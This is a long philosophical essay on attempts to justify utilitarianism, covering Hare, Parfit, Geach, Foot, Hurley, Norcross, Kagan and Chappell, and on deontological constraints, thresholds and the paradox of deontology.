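Hare tried to derive utilitarianism without imaginary choices under risk. In "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", which Sen and Williams also reprinted, he starts from the view that all moral judgements, in their central uses, are prescriptive and universal. They are prescriptive because they tell people what to do, and universal because whoever makes one must make the same judgement about every exactly similar situation.

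In the earlier boat example, if you took the unwilling owner's boat to fetch the tired swimmer, the swimmer would gain 5 units and the owner would lose 4. If you say that you ought to take it, you are also telling others to take it in a similar situation where you are the owner. Hare insists that you must imagine being the owner with his wishes, not your own. As the owner you would want the boat left alone, and as the swimmer you would want, a little more strongly, somebody to come for you. Hare borrows from the philosopher C. I. Lewis the idea of imagining that you will occupy everybody's position in random order. You would then want what is best for all of them taken together, so you would prescribe taking the boat if you were fully informed and had time to think. In everyday life, Hare wants people to follow simpler principles.

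Hare thinks this reasoning is formally very close to Rawls's, and that Rawls avoided a utilitarian result only by relying heavily on intuitions. Hare's critics reply that he himself relies on more than the logic of "ought". One questionable step is the move from giving everyone's interests equal weight to seeking the greatest total benefit. Hare says that giving equal weight "seems to mean" treating equal benefits as equally valuable, whoever receives them. But a supporter of the priority view can, without misusing the word "ought", prescribe that benefits to the badly off count for more in every similar situation, whichever position she might be in. To exclude her principle, Hare needs to assume that I should balance different people's gains and losses as I would if I were going to experience them all myself, which is very close to the step Rawls objected to.

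Hare also assumes that when I make a moral judgement, I must count my own ideals only as desires that I have as one of the people affected. He accepts that on this view a Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. He replies that no actual Nazi had such intense desires, and that our ordinary moral reactions aren't designed for fantastic cases. That may be true, but his view still makes the wrongness of persecution depend on how strongly the persecutors feel. Someone who thinks persecution is wrong doesn't usually regard this conviction as a desire to be weighed against theirs, and she can apply it to all similar cases without doing so.

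Even if we accept these assumptions, we need a way to tell that the swimmer's wish is stronger than the owner's. According to Broome, Hare treats this as a question about what other people's experiences are like. But most preferences come with no experience. Broome would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 rather than £119,900, but he doesn't have time to feel all these preferences, let alone compare their intensity.

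If Hare's argument worked, utilitarianism would rest on what it means to make a moral judgement. He couldn't treat it as a bedrock moral fact, because he thought moral judgements prescribe rather than describe. Someone who declined to make moral judgements would also not be committed to utilitarianism. Hare called the result a "Kantian or Christian variety of utilitarianism", and wasn't much interested in whether it deserved the name.

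### Parfit and what everyone could rationally choose

Parfit's argument in *On What Matters* (2011) starts from consent. Kant thought that we should act only on principles that we could will to be universal laws. Parfit revised this to say that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He then argued roughly as follows:

1. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
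2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles, because they would make things go best.
3. Nobody has other reasons, such as reasons of self-interest, that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
4. So everyone could rationally choose these principles.
5. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

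Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer can reach either one person on one rock or five on another. The person alone has a strong reason to want a principle that would save her, but also an impartial reason to want the five to live. Parfit thinks she could rationally choose either way. The five couldn't rationally choose a principle that would let them die, since their own interests and the impartial reasons both favour saving them. So the principle of saving the larger number is the only one that everybody could rationally choose.

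The argument depends most on its third premise. Parfit supports it with something like Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason, on which people can often rationally choose either what is best for themselves and those close to them or what is best overall. Not everyone will agree that choosing what is best overall is always rational. If the person on the first rock were your child, Parfit would have to say that you could rationally choose a principle on which the rescuer leaves her there to save five strangers. Some parents would say that their reasons to save the child are decisive.

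Even if the premise is true, a critic can object that what somebody could rationally accept is a poor guide to what others may impose on her. You could rationally give most of your savings to strangers, but it doesn't follow that you would be unreasonable to refuse, or that they may take the money. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection avoids this problem, since a person can reject a principle that would burden her greatly to give small benefits to many others, even if those benefits add up to a better outcome. Scanlon also excludes appeals to the impersonal goodness or badness of outcomes as reasons for rejecting a principle, and the second step of Parfit's argument depends on such appeals.

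Parfit thinks Scanlon should lift this ban. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, he describes a community that adopts an energy policy which benefits its own members slightly but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live then would never have existed under a better policy. Their lives are worth living, so they have no complaint on their own behalf, and the people who would have lived better lives never exist. If the policy is wrong, as Parfit thinks it may well be, somebody must be able to reject it because it makes things go worse. This is a strong argument for letting the goodness of outcomes count as a reason to reject principles, but once it counts, it is no surprise that a contract can lead to principles with the best outcomes.

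Those principles needn't be utilitarian, because Parfit doesn't think the best outcome is always the one with the greatest total. Suppose a doctor can either save Jack from dying at 30, so that he lives to 70, or give five more years to each of several people who will live to 70 anyway. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that the doctor should treat Jack even if there are twenty others, who would gain 100 years in total compared with Jack's 40. If Jack and the others would all die at 30 without help, Parfit would rather give five years each to Jack and six others, a total of 35 years, than 40 years to Jack alone.

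Parfit thus derives a form of rule consequentialism that takes account of how benefits are distributed. In his argument, the principles have authority because everyone could rationally choose them, but everyone could do so largely because the principles would make things go best. A consequentialist may wonder why she can't appeal to the results directly and leave out the agreement. Parfit's remarks about Scanlon's test suggest an answer. He thinks that when an act breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, this can make the act unjustifiable to others and give them reason for indignation. If the same is true of principles that everyone could rationally choose, the agreement helps to explain why an act is wrong, even though the results determine which principles people agree on.

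## What a rule to maximise must take from elsewhere

Parfit argues that everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best, but people can't do this until they know what makes things better. The American philosopher Peter Railton has made the same point about consequentialism in general, which isn't a particular morality until it is combined with an account of what is good. One consequentialist might care only about pleasure and another only about the survival of species, and they could end up working against each other.

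The two share a principle that isn't specifically moral. Samuel Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, calls it maximising rationality. If one option is certain to achieve your goal better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. The principle doesn't specify which goal to have, so an egoist who always pursues his own greatest advantage maximises just as consistently as a utilitarian. Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, likewise describes consequentialism as ordinary instrumental rationality combined with a list of the ends worth pursuing.

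A utilitarian has to add a ranking of outcomes to the rule to maximise. She also has to explain why the best act is required rather than merely better than the others, and what attitudes fit people who do or don't perform it. If she can't do this without borrowing from other moral ideas, her principle doesn't stand on its own.

### Is any outcome simply good?

Suppose a utilitarian says that policy B has the better outcome because its total is 36 and policy A's is 30. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good", unlike "red", always needs a noun to complete it. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. We couldn't discover that it is a good car by one of us learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal,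 as it would be if it were simply something that is a flea and is also big.

For Geach, there are good cars, good burglars and good human acts, but nothing is just good. We take the standard from the noun, and "event" is too empty a word to supply one. The killing of Julius Caesar, his example, was bad for Caesar as a living creature but a fine end for someone who hoped to be worshipped as a god. We can also ask whether the killers acted well or badly, but Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the event itself was good or bad. On this view, policy B may be a good thing to happen to the first person and a bad thing to happen to the third, and there is no further question about whether it is a good thing to happen.

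The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson also denied that anything is simply good, and both she and Geach hoped to show that utilitarians have no subject matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, Geach thinks a remark like "it's good that you came" leaves out a noun, whereas Thomson thinks it leaves out whom or what your coming is good for.

One common reply is that we do use "bad" without a noun in mind. Someone may think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while admitting that it is an excellent missile. Geach or Thomson could answer that she means it is bad for the people living under it. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, accepts that "good" needs a noun and supplies one. Utilitarians call states of affairs good, so perhaps a simply good outcome is just a good state of affairs. This meets Geach's grammatical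 objection, but we know what makes a knife good because we know what knives are for, and states of affairs aren't for anything. A utilitarian who says that a good state of affairs contains a lot of well-being is stating her theory, and she can't claim to have learned it from the meaning of the words.

She could also build up from Thomson's "good for" and say that the best outcome has the largest sum of what is good for each individual. The encyclopedia's counterexample is that wearing a certain outfit in the sun all day may be bad for your tan line, but nobody thinks the good of tan lines belongs in the sum. So she has to decide whose good counts. The obvious answer is that only creatures with lives of their own matter, which is already a moral judgement, though few people would dispute it.

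Perhaps the neatest reply is to stop talking about good outcomes. The utilitarian criterion mentions only total well-being, and Eyal's judge, who frees the assassin, accepts it while believing that punishment would have the better outcome. Neither Geach nor Thomson can call that criterion senseless. But the judge can no longer recommend it by asking how it could ever be wrong to bring about the best outcome, because she no longer claims that the outcome with the most well-being is the best.

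### Foot on the best state of affairs

Many people find that question hard to answer, including some who are sure that consequentialism is false. The British philosopher Philippa Foot wanted to know why. In a 2002 interview, published in *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she said that she could never get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like the best state of affairs, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her.

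In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (two versions, 1983 and 1985), Foot argued that consequentialism owes its "spellbinding force" to the simple thought that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Once we grant that there are better and worse states of affairs in the consequentialist's sense, anyone who says that we mustn't kill one person to prevent several killings seems to be telling us to make the world worse. Foot therefore refused to accept that there are better and worse states of affairs in that sense.

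Foot accepted that we sometimes rank states of affairs. A benevolent person wants others to do well, and if she can rescue either a small group or a large one, she will think it better to save the large one. But justice is also a virtue, and its rules about truth-telling, rights and fair shares limit what benevolence may pursue. If justice forbids an act, Foot says, we can't go on to ask whether the act and its results together make a better state of affairs than refraining would. In the case of the boat whose owner won't lend it, a benevolent person may know that taking it would gain the swimmer 5 units and lose the owner 4. But if taking it is unjust, she has no use for the thought that the theft and the gain together are better overall.

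In the 1983 version Foot said that "good state of affairs" has no meaning when applied to an unjust act together with its consequences. She dropped that sentence in 1985 but still held that the phrase, used this way, has no clear sense in ordinary moral thought. Consequentialists can give it one, but then they are using their own theory to make its critics look paradoxical. Foot ends by asking us to get used to the idea that there is "simply a blank where consequentialists see 'the best state of affairs'".

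Scheffler gives three reasons for doubting this. The most direct is that we seem to have no trouble understanding the idea that Foot says has no clear sense. Many moral dilemmas are hard because violating someone's rights would produce better results overall than respecting them, and people who aren't consequentialists describe the dilemmas in those words too. Foot can't appeal to some philosophers' view that the benefits and harms of different people can't be added together, because she allows that the idea of maximum welfare has an important place in morality.

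He also thinks that the puzzle remains even if we don't mention states of affairs. Suppose that several people will break a certain moral rule unless I break it once. I can count the violations without ranking states of affairs, and I can still ask how it could be rational to forbid the act that would lead to the fewest violations. Foot could reply that there is no point of view from which fewer violations are preferable, and that people should keep the rule because having the virtues is part of living well. Scheffler isn't sure that Foot would say this, but he rejects the reply on the grounds that injustice would then be wrong only because it is bad for the unjust person, which is hardly our ordinary objection to it.

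Finally, if the consequentialist's question were nonsense or private jargon, it would be a mystery why it bothers anyone. Scheffler thinks it bothers us because it draws on maximising rationality, which we all use every day and have good reason to trust.

I think Scheffler is right about the meaning of the words, but that helps the utilitarian less than it may seem to. When we say that violating someone's rights would have better results on the whole, we often mean only that people would be better off in total. Foot can accept this and say that it describes what a benevolent person would care about if nothing else were at stake. It doesn't follow that this ranking of outcomes should guide us when a right is involved. Someone who aims to minimise rights violations is not a utilitarian, because she is counting violations rather than well-being.

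### The best thing to do and the best outcome

Paul Hurley (2017) argues in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not* that much of consequentialism's appeal comes from an ambiguity. Nearly everyone agrees that it is always permissible to do what's best. Consequentialists take this to mean that we may always bring about the best outcome, but it could equally mean that we may always perform the best action, the one the best reasons support.

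We often rank actions without ranking outcomes. Someone who has a third drink while thinking that it would be better to stop is comparing two things she could do, and she needn't have any view about which world is better. It also sounds odd to tell a man that he shouldn't have done something he had conclusive reasons to do. So Hurley accepts that we may always do what it is best to do, but he denies that the claim that we may always bring about the best outcome is equally obvious.

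In Hurley's example, if I lie to you, two other people who would have told equally damaging lies will somehow end up telling the truth. The outcome in which I lie contains fewer lies and may well be better. But common sense suggests that I have a reason not to lie to you that doesn't come from any general reason to reduce the number of lies. If that reason is decisive, telling the truth is the best thing I can do, and I avoid the paradox of believing that it is wrong to do what is best. Hurley adds that on the common-sense view broken promises are bad things to happen because they are bad things to do, and consequentialists have this the wrong way round.

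Hurley thinks that the question of whether the right or the good comes first, which Rawls made central, has helped to hide all this. It encourages us to assume that only outcomes can be good or better, and that acts can only be right or wrong. Geach would have agreed with him here, since he thought that "good act" makes sense and "good event" doesn't.

Consequentialists can accept that it is always permissible to do the best act, and then add a premise about what makes an act best. Broome identifies the goodness of an act with the goodness of its consequences. Portmore holds that a person has most reason to bring about the world she has most reason to want. He lets that world differ from one person to another, so I may have most reason to want a world in which I don't lie. If either of them is right, the best act always brings about the best outcome.

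Hurley replies that such a premise is a disputed theory about reasons, so it can't be as obvious as the thought that we may do what's best. Daniel Muñoz similarly argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentialism is compelling because of an outcome-based view of action, which removes the difference between killing and letting die.

Utilitarians therefore have to argue for the theory about reasons, though it may still be true. They might use Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being aims at good in general, or Smart's generalised benevolence. The thought about outcomes also has some appeal without that theory. If a rescuer can save one person or five and nobody's rights are at stake, few people need a theory of reasons to see that saving the five is better. But Foot always left such cases to benevolence. The dispute is about cases where justice forbids the act with the better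 results, and intuitions about rescues don't settle those.

### From better to required

Even if a utilitarian can rank acts from better to worse, the ranking does not by itself establish that anyone has to do the better one. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Alastair Norcross argues that consequentialists should stop at the ranking. On his scalar view, an act is morally better than its alternatives, and there is more moral reason to do it, entirely to the extent that the world containing it is better. He doesn't think that morality also makes demands.

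Suppose the best thing you can do is give $1,000 to charity, and among smaller gifts, larger ones are always better. The utilitarian criterion then makes a gift of $500 wrong, just like giving nothing. Under this criterion, an act can't be permissible but less than the best, nor can anyone do more than duty requires. Few of us would ever act permissibly. A scalar utilitarian says only that $500 is better than $100 and worse than $1,000, which is much easier to believe.

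There are other ways to make room. A satisficing consequentialist says that we must do enough good but needn't do the most. If she draws the line at $500, the three views compare like this:

| | Giving $100 | Giving $500 | Giving $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Satisficing | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted, and better |
| Scalar | Worst of the three | Better | Best of the three |

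Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, points out that the complaint about excessive demands can't show that consequentialists should give up on rightness, because satisficing answers it too. He also doesn't find the complaint compelling, and even Norcross doubts the intuitions behind it. Chappell remarks that although satisficing, or settling for good enough, makes sense as a practical strategy, it is puzzling as an account of what we should ultimately aim at.

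Scheffler's solution is a prerogative that lets each person give her own projects more weight than they have from an impersonal point of view. Suppose I may count my own losses three times. I may then refuse to give up 10 units of well-being so that a stranger can gain 12, since my loss counts as 30, but not if he would gain 40. I may still make either sacrifice, so doing what is best is always allowed but not always required. Scheffler bases the extra weight on the claim that a moral theory should take account of some important fact about persons, not on the ranking of outcomes, and a utilitarian who adopts the prerogative has given up her criterion.

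### Kagan's defence of right and wrong

Kagan finds it hard to say what Norcross's view is. Much of the book suggests that consequentialists should get rid of rightness. Elsewhere, Norcross says that an act is wrong if its results are worse than those of whichever alternative the conversation makes relevant. Perhaps he means only that rightness isn't part of the fundamental core that all consequentialists share. Kagan thinks that is plausible, since maximisers and satisficers disagree about rightness and both are consequentialists. But if Norcross can add an account of rightness to that core, a maximiser can too.

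Norcross also argues that right and wrong are all or nothing, whereas the differences between acts come in degrees. Kagan sees no conflict, because a maximiser ranks acts as Norcross does and so can say that gifts of $100 and $500 are both wrong and that $100 is worse.

Norcross has a more interesting argument about two donors, Smith and Jones. Kagan finds it confusing and repairs it as follows. Smith ought to give 10 per cent of his income and is wavering between 9 and 10. Jones ought to give 15 per cent and is wavering between 11 and 12. The extra 1 per cent would do the same amount of good from either, and you can persuade only one of them to give it. If you persuade Smith, he will do the right thing, whereas Jones will fall short whatever you say. Yet a consequentialist has no more reason to persuade Smith than to persuade Jones. Norcross concludes from his own version that the difference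 between right and wrong isn't significant.

Kagan agrees that you have no extra reason to persuade Smith, but thinks that the difference should still matter to Smith himself. We use "right" and "wrong" wherever it is possible to make a mistake. Someone who acts wrongly has made the mistake of not acting on a morally decisive reason, and he can't learn this from a theory that ranks acts without calling any of them a mistake. Kagan responds similarly to the point that an act's being obligatory isn't a further reason to do it, beyond the good it would do. He accepts this for consequentialists, but says that to call an act obligatory is to say that the reasons you already have settle the matter.

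This is a good defence of having a concept of rightness but, as Kagan says himself, not of the utilitarian criterion in particular. Maximisers think that even a slight shortfall is a mistake, satisficers think that only a larger one is, and choosing between them "requires further argument". The ranking can't provide that argument, because both sides accept it. A utilitarian needs the further claim that the balance of reasons is always decisive, so that if taking the boat is better by a single unit, leaving it is a mistake. Sidgwick's axiom, which says what a rational being *ought* to aim at, contains something like this claim, but someone who starts only from the value of well-being still needs to add it.

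Mill suggested another way to draw the line: an act is wrong if it would be appropriate to punish or reproach the person who did it. Norcross thinks this causes trouble for consequentialists in particular, and it might do so in two ways. If "appropriate" means useful, whether an act is wrong depends on the effects of blaming people for it, which may differ from the effects of the act. An act that did enormous harm would not be wrong if reproaching the agent only made things worse. If "appropriate" means deserved, the utilitarian has brought in a moral idea that her theory doesn't explain.

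### The character that fits the theory

Blame is one of several attitudes that can be useful without being deserved. Chappell calls an attitude "fitting" when its object merits it. It is fitting to desire what is desirable, to admire what is admirable and to believe what the evidence supports. If an evil demon rewarded you for believing that the earth is flat, the belief would be useful, and you might do well to acquire it, but it would be no more credible than before.

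Chappell uses this distinction to restate an old complaint about utilitarian character. Critics such as Bernard Williams described the utilitarian as someone who calculates before every act, sees other people as containers for well-being and would commit an atrocity without hesitation if the calculation favoured it. Chappell puts the objection in two steps. Anyone who had fully taken utilitarianism to heart would be like this, and anyone like this is morally defective. If both steps are right, utilitarianism is false, because fully taking the true moral theory to heart can't make someone morally defective.

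Utilitarians usually reply that their theory is a criterion of rightness and doesn't tell people to calculate. Chappell thinks this misses the point, because the critics are asking which character the theory implies is fitting, not which character it recommends as useful. A utilitarian also can't avoid the question by saying that her theory is only about acts. The claim that we ought always to maximise happiness is at least hard to reconcile with the claim that it is fitting to prefer saving your own child to saving two strangers, so she has to address such claims.

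He also rejects a suggestion based on Railton's work, that the fitting utilitarian has whatever motives do the most good. He objects that if a demon made malice useful, as in the pill case, she would want innocent people to suffer for its own sake, and no utilitarian could think that fitting.

Chappell separates what people want from how they pursue it. The theory of the good specifies what a fitting utilitarian wants, which is the well-being of each sentient creature. To know how to pursue it, we also need an account of instrumental rationality for creatures with minds like ours, who couldn't achieve much by working out expected values all day. A competent person has reasonable beliefs about her surroundings, doesn't waste attention on the past, relies on good habits, and has some sense of when a situation is strange enough that she should stop and think. Chappell calls such dispositions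 well calibrated when they are valuable because of the actions they tend to produce, so a disposition that is valuable only because a demon rewards it doesn't qualify.

This utilitarian sees a child drowning in a pond and goes in after her without thinking about permissibility or total good. She also keeps her promises. Even if breaking one would do slightly more good, she normally won't ask whether it would, because there is nothing unusual about a promise. If she does ask, she will have trouble telling, since her judgement may be self-serving and a reputation for reliability is valuable. Keeping the promise and getting on with something more important is clearly more sensible than breaking it anyway or spending time on a question with little at stake. Even if her first estimate favours breaking it, she knows that most such estimates are wrong, and she has no special reason to trust her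 own. If the voice of God assured her that breaking it would be better, she would break it, and Chappell doesn't find that troubling.

He gives the same kind of answer to Michael Stocker's objection that a maximiser must regret every good thing she fails to get, as narcissists and perfectionists do. A missed good may be regrettable, and she would regret it if she dwelt on it, but she usually has better things to think about.

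Chappell hopes that this also weakens the familiar objection about a surgeon who kills one patient to give organs to five others. In any realistic situation he would be recklessly overconfident, so we are right to think there is something wrong with him. Once we have explained that reaction, we may be less sure that we have a separate and reliable sense that the act itself would be wrong even if it did the most good. That seems a fair warning about intuitions. But people who share the intuition often say it remains when they imagine a surgeon who knows for certain what will happen, and recklessness can't explain it then.

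Chappell's answer works best against complaints about how utilitarians deliberate. It helps less with the parent who would rather save her own child than two strangers. Good habits may lead her to save her child without calculating, but the objection concerns what she wants. If the only fitting desires are for everyone's well-being, and equal benefits to different people matter equally, she ought to hope that somebody saves the strangers instead. A utilitarian can insist that our contrary feeling is natural but mistaken, though many people will find it easier to give up utilitarianism than to accept this.

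The link between goodness and fitting desire also gives the utilitarian an answer to Foot. Chappell suggests that calling the general happiness good may just mean that it is fitting to desire it. "The best state of affairs" would then mean the one it is most fitting to want, so the phrase wouldn't be left blank. But Foot's benevolent person wishes that there were fewer killings, yet doesn't wish for a killing that would bring this about, whoever commits it. If her wishes are fitting, the outcome with the fewest deaths isn't always the best one, even on Chappell's account of "best". To show that her wishes aren't fitting, a utilitarian would have to argue about justice and benevolence, and she couldn't begin by assuming that the outcome with more well-being is the one to want.

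## Acts that are wrong in themselves

Foot's benevolent person wants fewer killings, but she won't kill anyone to bring that about. People who agree with her often say killing is wrong in itself. Utilitarians also think most killings are wrong, so "in itself" must add something.

Someone who calls an act wrong in itself is making a claim about why it is wrong. A feature of an act counts against it in itself if it does so directly, rather than by making the outcome worse. One way to find out whether someone thinks this about lying is to ask her to compare two acts with equally good results, one of which involves a lie. A utilitarian has no preference between them. Someone who still sees a reason to avoid the lie thinks that lying counts against an act in itself, though she may also think other reasons sometimes outweigh it. A particular lie is wrong in itself, all things considered, if being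 a lie makes it wrong even when no alternative has a better outcome.

An act that is wrong in itself may still be defined partly by its effects. Killing someone includes that person's death, so a deontologist who forbids killing does care about a consequence. But she thinks it matters whether you caused the death or only failed to prevent it, while a utilitarian thinks this matters only if it affects total well-being.

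### Broad, Anscombe and Ross

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the word "deontological" its modern use in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). In a teleological theory, the rightness of an act always depends on its tendency to produce good or bad consequences. In a deontological theory, an act of a certain kind is always right or wrong in certain circumstances, "no matter what its consequences might be". Broad thought that pure theories of either type were theoretical extremes and that most actual theories were mixed. Rawls later used "deontological" more broadly.

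Anscombe cared most about Broad's phrase "no matter what". In "Modern Moral Philosophy" she complained that the best-known English moral philosophers since Sidgwick had all left it open whether killing the innocent might be right if enough depended on it. She contrasted them with the Jewish and Christian tradition, which forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. She refused to argue with anyone who thought executing an innocent person might be an option, saying that he "shows a corrupt mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls this sort of remark a rhetorical excess, and it won't persuade a utilitarian who wants to know why no consequences could justify the execution.

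But Anscombe thought that likely consequences can sometimes affect whether an act is unjust. Taking someone's machine without permission is normally unjust, but she thought it may not be if you need the machine to cause an explosion that will divert a flood. She held that punishing a man for something he clearly didn't do is unjust whatever the likely consequences.

Anscombe counted Ross among her opponents. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross listed seven duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs we have done, to repay kindness, to see that people get the happiness they deserve, to help others, to improve ourselves and to avoid harming anyone. He called them *prima facie* duties because a weightier one can override them. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend may break the appointment to help accident victims.

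Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would bring him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring somebody else 1,001, with all other results equal. A utilitarian must say that you ought to break the promise. Ross thinks this is clearly false, although a much larger difference might justify breaking it. He also holds that the duty not to harm is generally stricter than the duty to help, so we shouldn't normally kill one person to keep another alive.

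According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that lets good results outweigh these duties is in danger of collapsing into consequentialism. That would happen if the duties were only rules of thumb for finding the best results. But Ross thinks they have weight of their own, which is why he and the utilitarian disagree about the 1,001 units. He is still open to the objection that he has no method for deciding how much more good it takes to outweigh a duty. He accepts this and thinks people have to judge each case.

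### What happens before the act

Alicorn, a blogger, gives a simpler account of the contrast in *Deontology for Consequentialists* (2010). A consequentialist judges an act by what happens afterwards, while a deontologist judges it by facts from before or during the act, such as whether the agent had made a promise, what she intended, what kind of act it was and what rights the people affected had. When a deontologist says that lying is wrong, her reason may be that people have a right to the truth, or that she swore to be honest. She isn't predicting how many people will end up with false beliefs.

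This also explains how foreseen results can matter to a deontologist. Suppose a factory owner empties a tank into a river and the waste poisons a village well. A consequentialist can condemn the act because of the harm alone. In Alicorn's account, a deontologist also asks whether the owner knew this would happen. If he did, the deontologist asks whether he intended it or neglected a duty to prevent it, and if he didn't, whether he should have found out. The harm makes his knowledge relevant, but his knowledge and duties make the act wrong.

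The timing test is useful but not exact, because some consequentialists judge an act by the results the agent could reasonably expect, which depend on her evidence at the time of the act. Alicorn notices this overlap and sets such theories aside. Comparing two acts with equally good results avoids the difficulty, because the comparison doesn't depend on when the relevant facts occurred.

### Absolute and threshold constraints

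The claim that killing the innocent is wrong whatever the results is much stronger than the claim that it is wrong in itself, and neither implies that results don't matter. Hardly any deontologist thinks that results never matter. Ross's list includes a duty to help people, which requires constant attention to results. Even someone who thinks that no results could ever justify murder can use results to choose which of two hospitals to fund.

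Deontologists disagree about whether a constraint may ever be broken. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A threshold deontologist, by contrast, thinks a constraint holds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough. She may forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. In some versions the threshold also varies with the wrong, so that it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Nozick, who is famous for defending strict rights, said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether they hold even when violating them would prevent a catastrophe.

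It is hard to say why a threshold should be at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000, even if having one seems a sensible compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odder problem. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a bomb threatens 999 people. The constraint forbids torturing an innocent person to find the bomb. But if you first pull one more person into danger, there are 1,000 people to save, and the torture becomes permissible. Everybody in danger then survives, so it can seem that you should endanger the extra person.

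A threshold deontologist can answer that nobody may create an emergency to escape a constraint. She can also say that the threshold is vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Vagueness explains why she can't name the number, but it doesn't explain why the constraint is worth a certain number of lives. The utilitarian doesn't have this problem, because she gives the constraint no weight of its own. An absolutist doesn't have it either, but he has to keep the constraint even if a million people die as a result.

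### One killing to prevent two

*Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes in general terms a case in which one person can stop two others from each violating somebody's rights, but only by violating a third victim's rights in the same way. In a version where the violations are killings, Anna can prevent two murderers from killing one victim each, but only by killing a stranger. If she does, one person will die instead of two. A utilitarian says that she should kill the stranger if nothing else is at stake. Most people think that she shouldn't.

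This case tests more than Ross's promise does, because both sides involve the same kind of wrong. Portmore uses this feature to define a constraint in *Consequentializing Constraints*. A moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids that act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. Such a constraint need not be absolute, since it might yield if the act would prevent 1,000 such wrongs.

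Bernard Williams's example, from "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), is harder to judge. Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives and the villagers beg him to accept.

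Utilitarians think Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought he probably should, but denied that this was obvious. He argued that utilitarianism makes Jim as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for the one he would cause, and so cannot account for the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what *he* does". If Jim refuses, Pedro does the killing, and Williams found it misleading to describe the twenty deaths as something Jim does to the world through Pedro.

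Deontologists disagree about cases like Jim's because they disagree about what a constraint forbids. If it forbids intending an innocent person's death, even as a means to something good, Jim must refuse. He must also refuse if it forbids using a person's body or life without consent, unless the captive he shoots has agreed. But some deontologists think hastening a death that is about to happen anyway isn't the kind of causing that a constraint forbids, and they would let Jim shoot.

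The captive Jim shoots would die whatever Jim did, whereas Anna's stranger would otherwise have gone on living. Shooting one captive is better for the other nineteen than refusing, and worse for nobody, except that the one who is shot loses a few minutes of life. If Jim chooses by lot, each captive's chance of survival rises from zero to nineteen in twenty. Someone can therefore agree with the utilitarian about Jim and still think it wrong for Anna to kill, so Jim's case is weak evidence against constraints in general.

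### The paradox of deontology

If killing is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid Anna from doing the one thing that would reduce the number of killings. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and Scheffler raised it against Foot.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered a "utilitarianism of rights", which would require us to minimise the total number of rights violations, giving more weight to serious ones. He rejected it because he thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. He asked whether it is irrational to accept a constraint without also wanting to minimise breaches of it. He answered that side constraints express Kant's idea that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice them for other ends without their consent.

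Scheffler thinks this kind of answer leaves the puzzle unsolved. The two murderers' victims are ends in themselves too, and they don't consent either. If the trouble with killing the stranger is that it treats a person as a mere means, Anna can ask why she shouldn't prevent two such wrongs by committing one. The same question arises whatever a deontologist says is bad about breaking the constraint. Scheffler doesn't conclude that constraints are irrational, but he thinks their defenders still need to explain why they are not.

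A common reply is that a constraint gives each person a separate aim. Anna's aim is that *she* doesn't kill, and each murderer has the corresponding aim. The paradox then disappears, because she can't fulfil her aim by preventing other people's killings. Kamm has pointed out that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose that Anna herself has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and she can stop it only by shooting a bystander dead. If her aim were to kill as few people as possible, she should shoot him. Yet it seems just as wrong for her to shoot him as for anybody else to do it. The constraint seems to have more to do with the bystander than with how many people Anna kills.

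### Is wrongness something to minimise?

Another reply is that the paradox assumes what it needs to prove, that if an act is wrong we should want as few acts of that kind as possible. Some valuable things do not call for this attitude. Scanlon remarks in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that betraying a friend to make several new ones wouldn't show how much you valued friendship. Someone who values friendship is loyal to the friends she has. Similarly, someone who thinks we should respect a person's life may think the way to do so is not to take it.

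McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, defend constraints as Ross does, by holding that the right is independent of the good. On this view we can agree that two deaths are worse than one and that fewer murders would be good. But the stranger's moral claim against being killed by Anna doesn't come from the badness of murders, so it doesn't weaken when there are more murders to prevent.

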